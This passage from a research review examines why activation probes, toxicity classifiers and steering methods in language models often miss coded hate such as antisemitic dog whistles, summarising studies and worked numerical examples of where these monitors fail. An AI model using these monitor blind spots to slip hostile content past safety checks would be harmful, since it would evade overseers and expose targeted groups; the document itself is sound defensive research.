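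The evidence for this split is limited. The confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions affected refusal (0.85) about as much as judgement (0.79), and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. Engineers would have to check which information refusal depends on in their own model.

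### How to look for a coded sense

Two earlier studies come close to the question without answering it. *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) used a survey in which Swedes replaced dog whistles with other words to show how they understood them, then represented the replies with a small language model. When people found it hard to sort the replies into in-group and out-group meanings, the model's representations also separated them less well. Because these are representations of people's interpretations, they don't show what the model computes when it reads the dog whistle itself. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier for implicit hate on a language model's internal states, but they combined all the layers, so the classifier's success doesn't show where a coded meaning appears.

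A direct experiment could adapt the method of Sun and colleagues. Researchers would start with terms that the model can explain when asked, so that missing knowledge couldn't explain a negative result. They would then place the same sentence, such as "The cosmopolitan elite has ruined this city", after two sets of posts. One set would suggest an antisemitic speaker without mentioning Jews, and the other would suggest a speaker annoyed by expensive restaurants. The posts must come first because the activations at a word can't reflect later text.

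The researchers would save the activations at "cosmopolitan" and insert them into a question that asks whether a placeholder refers to worldly people or to Jews. The score s would be the change in the probability of "Jews" minus the change in the probability of "worldly people". A high score after the antisemitic posts wouldn't be enough, for two reasons. The question itself might prompt the model to recall the coded meaning, and the posts might make any later word seem related to Jews. The experiment would therefore also need the restaurant posts and a control word, such as "wealthy", in place of "cosmopolitan". The measure of interest would be

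E = (s₁ − s₂) − (s₃ − s₄)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores for "cosmopolitan" after the antisemitic and the restaurant posts, and s₃ and s₄ are the scores for "wealthy" after the same posts. With invented scores of 0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.04, E is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. A positive E would mean that the antisemitic context gives "cosmopolitan" a meaning that it doesn't give "wealthy". Researchers would repeat the measurement for many terms, at every layer, and at the words that follow each term.

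A choice between two answers could still miss a third interpretation, such as "city people". A natural language autoencoder could provide a more open test, because it describes activations in words and then tries to reconstruct them from the description (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied such tools to versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to conceal a secret word. For every version, some descriptions contained phrases such as "secret word" or "guessing game". This is encouraging, but recognising that a model is keeping a secret is easier than identifying the second meaning of a single word in a post.

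The experiment would also have to show that the model uses the coded sense. Researchers could swap the activations at "cosmopolitan" between the two versions of the text and then ask the model whom the speaker is attacking. If activations from the antisemitic version made "Jews" a more likely answer in the restaurant version, and random changes of the same size didn't, the coded sense would be influencing the model's interpretation.

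Finally, the researchers could run an existing harm probe on the same activations. If E were positive but the probe's score didn't rise, the probe would be at fault, and new training examples might fix it. If E stayed near zero for a term the model can define, retraining the probe would be unlikely to help. The researchers could then compare the aligned model with its base version to see whether alignment had removed the coded sense, as it seems to have done with the racial sense of "black".

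## What probes and toxicity classifiers respond to

An activation-based control can miss a dog whistle even when the model's activations encode its hostile meaning, because the control's weights respond to slurs or angry wording instead.

A hypothetical model has only two activations. The first measures how overt a text's wording is, and the second how strongly the text disparages a group. A probe on these activations has weights w = (0.8, 0.6), no constant term and a threshold of 0.7.

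| Text | Overt wording | Disparagement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Caught |
| Coded hate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Missed |
| Harmless swearing | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Wrongly flagged |

Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the swearing scores higher than the coded hate. But the activations contain enough information to separate them. With w = (0, 1), the three scores would be 1, 0.9 and 0, and a threshold of 0.7 would sort the texts correctly.

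Training can easily produce the worse weights. Suppose the training examples are open hate at (1, 1) and polite conversation at (0, 0). The weights (0.8, 0.6) separate these perfectly, so the mistake doesn't show up in the training data. Suppose the engineers then add coded hate to the harmful examples and swearing to the harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The harmful texts average (0.5, 0.95) and the harmless ones (0.5, 0), so the difference is (0, 0.95), a direction that ignores overt wording.

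A real model has thousands of unlabeled activations, so engineers can't find such a mistake by inspecting the weights. They have to infer it from the texts that the control gets wrong.

### Dog whistles and Perspective API

The most direct evidence on dog whistles comes from Perspective API, a text classifier. Its scores, from 0 to 1, estimate the probability that a reader would perceive a text as toxic, severely toxic or an attack on someone's identity.

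Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 openly hostile templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and filled the gap for a group's name with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. The resulting 7,665 sentences covered racism, antisemitism and transphobia. For each kind of prejudice, sentences that hid the target behind a dog whistle scored lower than the others on all three measures, even though the rest of the wording was the same.

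On average, Perspective scored sentences with slurs as less toxic than the same sentences with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The N-word almost always raised the score compared with "Black" or "Black people", but a highly derogatory slur for Jews did not. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise some slurs as names for groups of people, which would also explain the low scores for dog whistles.

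"Overt wording" can therefore include the plain name of a minority as well as offensive words. A classifier that relies on such names will miss attacks that avoid them and may flag harmless remarks that use them.

Some of the drop may be correct by Perspective's standard. Most readers don't know that "Skypes" can mean Jews, so a classifier that predicts their reactions should give the word a low toxicity score. The same problem affects any control trained on labels from people who don't know the coded meaning, even if the underlying model has learned it.

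### How much training data is openly offensive

*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed et al., 2025) checked the harmful posts in four common training datasets against a list of about 1,800 offensive terms. The share of harmful posts that contained none of these terms was 14% in Davidson, 20.8% in HateXplain, 36.2% in Founta and 71.7% in Waseem.

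A classifier trained on the Davidson data could find 86% of the harmful posts using only a word list. The other 14% aren't necessarily coded, since the list may lack some offensive terms and a post can be openly hostile without using one. Waseem shows that not every dataset has this problem.

Adding implicit examples to the training data didn't work at first. Almohaimeed and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rewrite about 51,000 openly harmful posts as implicit ones to train BERT, a small language model from 2018. BERT failed to learn both when they added the implicit versions to its training data and when they replaced the originals with them. The researchers think a model of this size may be unable to detect the harm in a sentence such as one telling a racial group to stay in its own neighbourhoods.

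A more selective method did better. The researchers wrote 500 carefully labelled test examples with GPT-4o's help and checked which ones the classifier got wrong. For each mistake, they found the most similar training posts among those whose labels matched the classifier's wrong answer. They then tried removing these posts, having GPT-4o relabel them, or adding implicit paraphrases of them. They report that F1 on implicit hate rose by 12.9 points overall.

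New examples help only if the underlying model can represent the difference they are meant to teach. Probes on larger models may have an advantage because those models have learned much more about what people imply.

### The case for probes

Probes perform well on the usual benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with guard models, which are separate language models trained to recognise harmful content. The probe reads Llama's final layer at the last token and runs in less than a millisecond. It is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of Llama's size.

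The probe reached an F1 of 99.1% on harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. It scored lower on two datasets that include hate speech among many other categories. On AEGIS 2.0 it scored 83.5%, better than the 81.9% scored by WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, slightly behind WildGuard (84.4%) and GPT-4 (86.1%).

Khatri and colleagues trained a probe for each dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. They didn't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the words. The scores show that a probe can learn a dataset's distinction between harmful and harmless text, but they don't show what the probes use to make that distinction.

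In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether more elaborate probes pick up subtler harm, using four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They extended the linear score w·x + b with terms that multiply activations together, so that a combination of activations could count as evidence even if none of them did alone. They also tried small neural networks. They trained all the probes on about 87,000 labelled texts from the WildGuardMix dataset.

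Linear probes had F1 scores of 95% to 98% on examples held back from the training data, but only 83% to 88% on the dataset's separate test set. More complex probes raised the test scores by at most about 1.5 points, although accuracy improved by as much as 10% for some kinds of harmful prompt. On average, using a more complex probe affected the scores much less than changing the set of examples did.

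Probes also work in practice. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a linear probe and a separate language-model classifier together protected against help with weapons better than either did alone. This suggests that the probe picked up information the classifier missed. However, harmful answers about weapons contain technical detail that a coded insult doesn't have.

### A probe that learned the phrasing

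A probe can be highly accurate on familiar data even when it has learned the wrong distinction. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of ordinary ones, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two sets.

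The researchers then tested the probes on prompts from other collections. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, while Dolly contains only harmless ones. The table shows the results for the largest model in each family. In every case, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged |
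|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTails | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Across all seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful prompts in the new collections. Probes on larger models did no better than those on smaller ones. Some probes flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can't explain the higher rate on harmless prompts, because the same threshold applied to both sets.

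A plausible explanation is that the probe detects questions rather than harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the two almost perfectly this way. It would then miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are mostly instructions, and flag many innocent questions in Dolly.

Wang and colleagues next trained simple classifiers that count words and short word sequences. These reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on the familiar datasets, mostly above 95%, so words alone are nearly enough to sort them. The probes may not have relied on words, though, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

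A second experiment tested more directly how much the probes relied on phrasing. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts to remove their harmful content but keep their structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these "cleaned" prompts as harmless.

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so this low accuracy means the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. (One caption in the paper describes the accuracy on cleaned prompts as high, which contradicts the figures.) When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The original phrasing had evidently caused most of the false alarms, though the paraphrases may also have resembled ordinary prompts in other ways.

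Alarming words also led the probes to flag harmless questions, with false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Probes missed most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench whichever layer they read. They caught 23% to 33% using the first layer, 32% to 46% using the middle layer and 34% to 43% using the last. Probes on the first layer, where activations reflect little context, classified 94% to 98% of the familiar data correctly. Base models and their aligned versions gave similar results.

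Yet when asked to judge the prompts, three of the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones and 99.8% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the question may have led the models to work out information that their activations didn't otherwise contain. If so, the probes failed partly because the models hadn't represented that information while reading the prompts.

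The experiment suggests that a probe for coded hate could learn the style of extremist forums if it is trained on posts from those forums and harmless posts from elsewhere. It would then flag innocent posts in that style and miss a dog whistle in a politician's speech.

### Training on prompts that share their alarming words

A probe may learn more about harm if it can't sort its training examples by easy clues such as alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so a probe that relies on the word "kill" gets one of them wrong.

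Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group it hadn't seen in training. Tsatsos also tested several text-only classifiers on the same groups, the best of which used sequences of three to five characters. The probes trained on XSTest were then applied to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

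| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier in all eight groups, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the difference could be due to chance. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca but about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

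The comparison may also overstate the probes' advantage. The text-only classifier learned only from 450 prompts, while a probe also draws on what the language model learned in training. A separate language model trained on the same prompts would also recognize that a "process" can be a computer program. The probes' lead on XSTest therefore shows that activations contain useful information beyond word counts, but a good text classifier might find that information too.

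Thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Poor threshold transfer could also explain some of the harm missed in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but not the cases in which their probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to later models built from the same base model. Some had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, and others had been trained further as chatbots. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A developer might also be able to keep an existing probe after training a model further on new slang, but the study did not test models trained this way. On the reasoning models, the old probes flagged even more of the harmless but alarming prompts,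 between 38% and 68% of them.

Engineers could match antisemitic uses of "cosmopolitan" with ordinary ones in the same way, but the ordinary uses would have to come from varied sources. If they all came from travel writing, the probe could learn to recognise travel writing instead of antisemitism.

### From harmful requests to hateful posts

A probe's success at detecting harmful requests is weak evidence that it would catch coded hate in posts. Requests are harmful because of what the answer would help someone do, and they usually have to name the thing they ask for. What makes a post hateful is what it conveys about people, which the writer may have good reason to leave unsaid. The failures that "how to" phrasing causes with requests may not carry over to posts either.

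Closer evidence comes from *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. The researchers used embedding models, which are language models trained to turn each text into a single list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a two-layer network to classify the embeddings as hateful or not. In one version they kept the embedding model fixed, which closely resembles training a probe. In the other they also adjusted, or fine-tuned, the embedding model.

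They trained each classifier on the implicitly hateful and harmless tweets in Latent Hatred, then tested it on other tweets from that dataset and on three other datasets. SBIC contains Reddit and Twitter posts that imply social biases. DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool a classifier, often by changing a few words so that the correct label flipped. The third is the human-checked part of ToxiGen. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced dataset.

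| Classifier | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (0.56 billion parameters), fixed | 72.8% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 67.1% |
| NV-Embed (7 billion), fixed | 79.8% | 72.7% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 71.4% |
| LAHN, an earlier method | 80.6% | 64.0% | 49.5% | 64.5% |

The classifiers did worse on new datasets, but their scores dropped less sharply than those of the probes for harmful requests. This may be partly because the hateful and harmless tweets in Latent Hatred come from the same kinds of extremist accounts, so style and topic are weaker clues to the label. When the researchers trained on SBIC instead, the fixed version of NV-Embed scored 85.6% on SBIC but only 63.6% on Latent Hatred.

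Fine-tuning NV-Embed raised its score by only 1.4 points on Latent Hatred, but by 4 to 8 points on the other datasets. Testing only on familiar data like Latent Hatred would have made the model look nearly as good without fine-tuning. The gains on the other datasets matter more for a control that has to handle new language.

These results may overstate how well probes would work on chatbots. Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model about the same size as NV-Embed, did worse than the fixed version of NV-Embed on every dataset, even after fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B also did worse. Embedding models learn to represent the meaning of a whole text in one list of numbers, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next token, so the activations a chatbot already computes may be harder to classify.

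The NV-Embed classifier made mistakes similar to Perspective's. It often flagged harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, and it missed hateful tweets that took background knowledge to recognize, such as knowing what the "alt-right" is. It confidently and correctly classified open calls to round people up and deport them.

Short invented sentences showed how much the named group mattered:

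| Sentence | Estimated probability of hate |
|---|---|
| "They are stupid" | 0.41 |
| "White people are stupid" | 0.53 |
| "Black people are stupid" | 0.65 |
| "Muslims are stupid" | 0.68 |
| "Muslims are superior" | 0.71 |

"Muslims are superior" doesn't disparage Muslims, yet it scored higher than the insult. The sentence with the vague "they" scored lower than any sentence that named a group. A dog whistle might also lower the score if the model didn't connect the term with its target. The researchers didn't test this, and they used too few sentences to show how general the pattern is.

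None of the four datasets separates coded vocabulary from other implicit hate, so even NV-Embed's 84.8% on ToxiGen is weak evidence that it could recognise when "Skype" is used as a slur.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Engineers might avoid some of these shortcuts if they could see what a probe responds to. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A probe built on features for hostility towards a group, and not on features for swearing, would be equivalent to choosing w = (0, 1) in the two-activation example.

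Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probes. They collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the activations directly.

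One method will sometimes win by luck, so the researchers tested whether adding feature-based probes to an engineer's options would help. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of training data, adding the feature-based probes slightly lowered the average AUC. Adding them also brought no consistent improvement when training data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, ordinary probes did better on average.

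Eight further tests trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, which is closest to the problem of changing codes. The feature-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature wasn't active at all on the French phrase. It depended heavily on the English words, although it had seemed to represent the concept.

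The features did help expose a shortcut. When the task was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it scored highest.

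These results come from the autoencoders available in early 2025, and none of the eight tests of changing text involved coded hate. The "living room" feature is still a reason for caution. A feature labeled "hatred of Jews" that is active on a slur might not be active on "Skype", even in a model that can explain what the word means on 4chan.

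## What steering does to coded harm

Steering changes what a model writes, so steering along a flawed direction could remove the slurs while keeping the hostility. A probe that uses the same direction misses coded hate but doesn't alter the text. Researchers have rarely tested steering on dog whistles, so most of the evidence comes from open toxicity, stereotypes and behaviours unrelated to hate.

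### Adding a direction, removing it and changing word probabilities

The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector, αv, to the activations of every text, hateful or not. Engineers can instead project a direction out, which removes only as much of it as a text contains. If w is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

h' = h − (w·h)w

The subtraction brings w·h, the distance along w, to zero.

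In the two-activation example, the first number measures overt wording and the second measures disparagement. The flawed probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.6), which have length 1. For open hate at (1, 1), w·h is 1.4, so projection subtracts 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.12, 0.84). For coded hate at (0, 0.9), w·h is 0.54, so projection subtracts (0.43, 0.32).

| Text | Before | After projection | Disparagement removed |
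|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 84% |
| Coded hate | (0, 0.9) | (−0.43, 0.58) | 36% |
| Harmless swearing | (1, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) | None to remove |

After steering, the coded text keeps almost two-thirds of its disparagement, but the probe gives all three texts a score of 0. An engineer who checked the result with the same probe would therefore think the steering had worked perfectly. With w = (0, 1), projection would remove all the disparagement from both hateful texts and leave the swearing unchanged.

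Subtracting a fixed vector from every text would reduce the coded text's disparagement more. Subtracting 1.4w lowers it from 0.9 to 0.06. But this also moves polite conversation from (0, 0) to (−1.12, −0.84), far from any ordinary text, and shifts like this can damage a model's writing.

One way to limit the damage is to steer only where a probe finds a problem. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. One of their methods changes a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of the probe's threshold. It reflects the activation across the threshold, so activations farther on the wrong side move more. Steering every token and steering only selected tokens both restored much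 of the honesty and compassion, but the selective methods preserved the models' general abilities better and caused less repetition in long conversations.

Selective steering depends on the probe, however. With the example's threshold of 0.7, it would alter the open hate (1.4) and the harmless swearing (0.8) but leave the coded hate (0.54) unchanged.

Expert-guided decoding doesn't touch the activations. It changes the probabilities of the next word after the model has computed them. DExperts, a method from 2021, runs two extra models alongside the main one: an "expert" trained further on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained further on toxic ones. The new probability of a word x is proportional to

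P_base(x) × (P_expert(x) / P_anti(x))^α

A word becomes less likely if the anti-expert favours it and more likely if the expert does. The table shows an invented example with three possible next words and α = 1.5.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 20% | 10% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Dog whistle | 20% | 30% | 20% | 24.6% |
| Harmless word | 60% | 60% | 40% | 73.7% |

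The slur's probability falls almost to zero, but the dog whistle's rises. In this example, the toxic comments contained few dog whistles, so training on them did not make the anti-expert more likely to produce the coded word. The coded word therefore gained part of the probability that the slur lost.

### Swear words in toxicity directions

Researchers can get a rough idea of what a direction represents by finding the words it makes more likely. They compare the direction with the list of numbers the model uses to predict each word, then look at the words that match best. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this at each layer of GPT-2 Medium for the main direction along which toxic sentences differed from harmless ones. The best matches were words such as "Painter" and "proper" in the first layer, largely swear words in several middle layers, and mostly single letters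 in the last layer.

A later paper, *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in Qwen3 0.6B and tested whether removing individual components would stop the swearing. Each layer's MLP outputs a weighted sum of many fixed vectors. Setting the weights of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other vectors could apparently combine to produce the same words. Some vectors that promoted neutral words promoted swear words when their weights were negative.

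The researchers therefore removed a whole set of directions, which they call a toxic subspace. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and extract several candidate directions from each layer.
2. Find the words that each candidate promotes most and calculate what share of them appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates with unusually high shares and combine them into a smaller set of directions.
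4. Project these directions out of the MLPs' weights, which changes the model permanently.

Removing these directions lowered the average toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.43 to 0.25 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.41, so the choice of directions mattered. Without the word list, toxicity fell only to 0.31, and the model's general language ability declined more.

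The word list makes the method better at removing open toxicity but could make it worse at removing coded hate. A direction that mainly promoted code words such as "Skype" would score zero in the second step, so the method would discard it. Duan and colleagues point out that another signal, such as an indicator of implicit bias, could replace the list, but they didn't test one. They also scored only the first ten tokens of each output, which is enough for a swear word but often too few for a stereotype. For scoring, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on public collections of online comments.

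A direction that promotes swear words most strongly may still represent hostility more broadly, since angry people swear. The lists of promoted words show which words steering would suppress most strongly, but finding out what else it suppresses would require an experiment with coded hate.

### Directions that change between layers

An engineer also has to choose which layers to steer. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes on many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, one per layer, and compared the probes' directions. Directions from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions were more similar among late layers than among early ones.

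This seems to conflict with the 2025 work on GPT-2, in which the five most toxic directions came from different layers but had cosines close to 1. That work selected the five by how many bad words they promoted, however, so they were likely to be similar. The Llama probes could use any information in each layer that helped separate toxic from harmless text. A model may represent swearing similarly across its middle layers but represent other signs of toxicity differently from layer to layer. The two studies also used different models and methods of finding directions.

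Atil and colleagues used their probes to retrain four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of nine layers spread through the network, the training penalised activations on toxic text for lying along that layer's toxicity direction. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% for a method that was designed to remove dangerous knowledge and doesn't use toxicity directions.

Layer-specific directions probably matter even more for coded language, because the hostile sense of a word like "cosmopolitan" depends on context. A direction from an early layer would contain little of that sense, and steering in the last layers might come too late to change how the model interprets the word.

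### The attempt to find a direction in ToxiGen

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tried to build a direction from implicit hate using ToxiGen, whose toxic statements contain almost no slurs, but could not find a valid one. Such a direction would be an obvious remedy if those built from open toxicity mostly capture swearing.

They mainly studied truth, searching for directions that, when added, made a model accept false statements and, when projected out, made it reject true ones. Projecting out a single truth direction changed between 98.6% and 100% of correct answers about simple facts in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

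They then tried two toxicity directions. The first was the difference between the average activations for ToxiGen's toxic and harmless statements. Projecting it out stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still didn't write toxic text. The second came from comparing the activations of a model that writes toxic text with those of a model that doesn't. Projecting it out made the output unintelligible.

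The second result is a clear failure, but the first is harder to interpret. If the direction represented toxicity, removing it might make a model less able to write toxic text, so the model's continued tendency to avoid such text doesn't prove that the direction was wrong. The loss of outright refusals suggests that the direction overlapped with the model's refusal direction. The attempt, which Yu and colleagues describe in one paragraph of an appendix, shows that a method that worked for truth did not carry over easily to implicit toxicity, but a better method might still find a direction for it.

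ToxiGen may also be too varied for a single direction. Its statements concern 13 minority groups, and the difference between harmful and harmless sentences may not be the same throughout. For example, a false claim about Muslims may differ from a harmless sentence about Muslims in one way, while an insult to disabled people differs from a harmless sentence about them in another. Averaging these differences into one direction could obscure them.

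### DExperts on ToxiGen prompts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tested DExperts on implicit hate. They had GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters, continue prompts from two datasets. They counted an output as safe if Perspective API gave it a toxicity score below 0.5.

| Prompts | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 with DExperts |
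|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 95.8% safe | 100% safe |
| ToxiGen | Not tested | 98.5% safe |

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. They suggest that the anti-expert, which was trained on openly toxic comments, had too few examples of implicit hate to learn to recognise it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

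The gap of 1.5 percentage points may be due to chance. The paper calls each set of prompts a subset of the dataset but doesn't say how many prompts each set contains. If each test had 200 outputs, the gap would be three unsafe outputs. Three failures split at random between two equally large tests would all land in the same test one time in four. With 2,000 outputs per test, the gap would be 30 failures, which chance would be very unlikely to explain.

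The missing ToxiGen result for GPT-2 alone is a bigger problem, because without it we can't tell how much harm DExperts removed. It removed most of the harm if GPT-2 alone produced 20% unsafe outputs on these prompts, but none if GPT-2 alone produced 1.5%. The researchers also let the model write up to 30 tokens on ToxiGen prompts but only 20 on the others, which gave it more chances to write something toxic.

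Perspective's weaknesses also make the result harder to interpret. Some of the 98.5% may be coded hate that Perspective missed, and some of the 1.5% may be harmless text that names a minority group. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may struggle with implicit hate. A better test would need an independent scorer.

The researchers also report that outputs took 3.2 seconds on average for ToxiGen prompts and 2.0 seconds for ordinary ones, which they interpret as the system working harder on difficult prompts. But DExperts runs the same three models for every token, however hard the prompt is. Longer outputs could explain most of the difference, since writing 30 tokens instead of 20 would raise the time from 2.0 to about 3.0 seconds.

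The experiment therefore says little about whether expert-guided decoding reduces implicit hate, and less about dog whistles, because ToxiGen usually names its targets.

### Why steering sometimes backfires

Even when steering works on average, it can push individual outputs the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a steering vector from 250 examples and recorded whether it raised or lowered the model's preference for the intended answer on 500 others.

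Steering reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase on about a third of the questions. This happened on 3% of questions for the behaviour that was easiest to steer and on 50% for the hardest, where steering was as likely to hurt as to help.

Two properties of the training examples predicted these differences. The first is how closely the differences between paired activations align. The steering vector is the average of those differences, so it represents each of them well if they point in roughly the same direction, but it may represent none of them if they scatter. The second is how clearly the two classes separate along the steering vector. If their activations overlap heavily, moving a text's activations towards one class's average may not change how the model treats the text.

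*Signatures of Steerability* extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. The measure that best predicted success was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2)

Here μ is the difference between the two class averages, and ‖μ‖ is its length. If the averages are 2 units apart and each class has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2. If each class has a total variance of 8, the ratio falls to 0.25. Across models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the answers, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also reports a simulation with a known true direction, in which the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the steering vector recovered that direction.

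These findings are correlations, and both studies used multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show directly how well steering would control open-ended text. But engineers can use them as the basis for a check that takes little effort before trying to steer a model away from coded hate.

Collecting more examples of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. In his thesis, Braun found that for most behaviours the steering vector changed little after about 150 examples. Changing the format of the training prompts also didn't help. Seven formats produced vectors with cosine similarities to one another as low as 0.07, yet all worked about equally well on average, and largely the same behaviours remained hard to steer.

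Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering either. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, Braun found that the two classes overlapped along the steering vector, but a classifier found a direction that separated them completely. He measured that separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifier. This makes the evidence weaker, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, a classifier can nearly always separate so few examples.

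### One direction for many kinds of code

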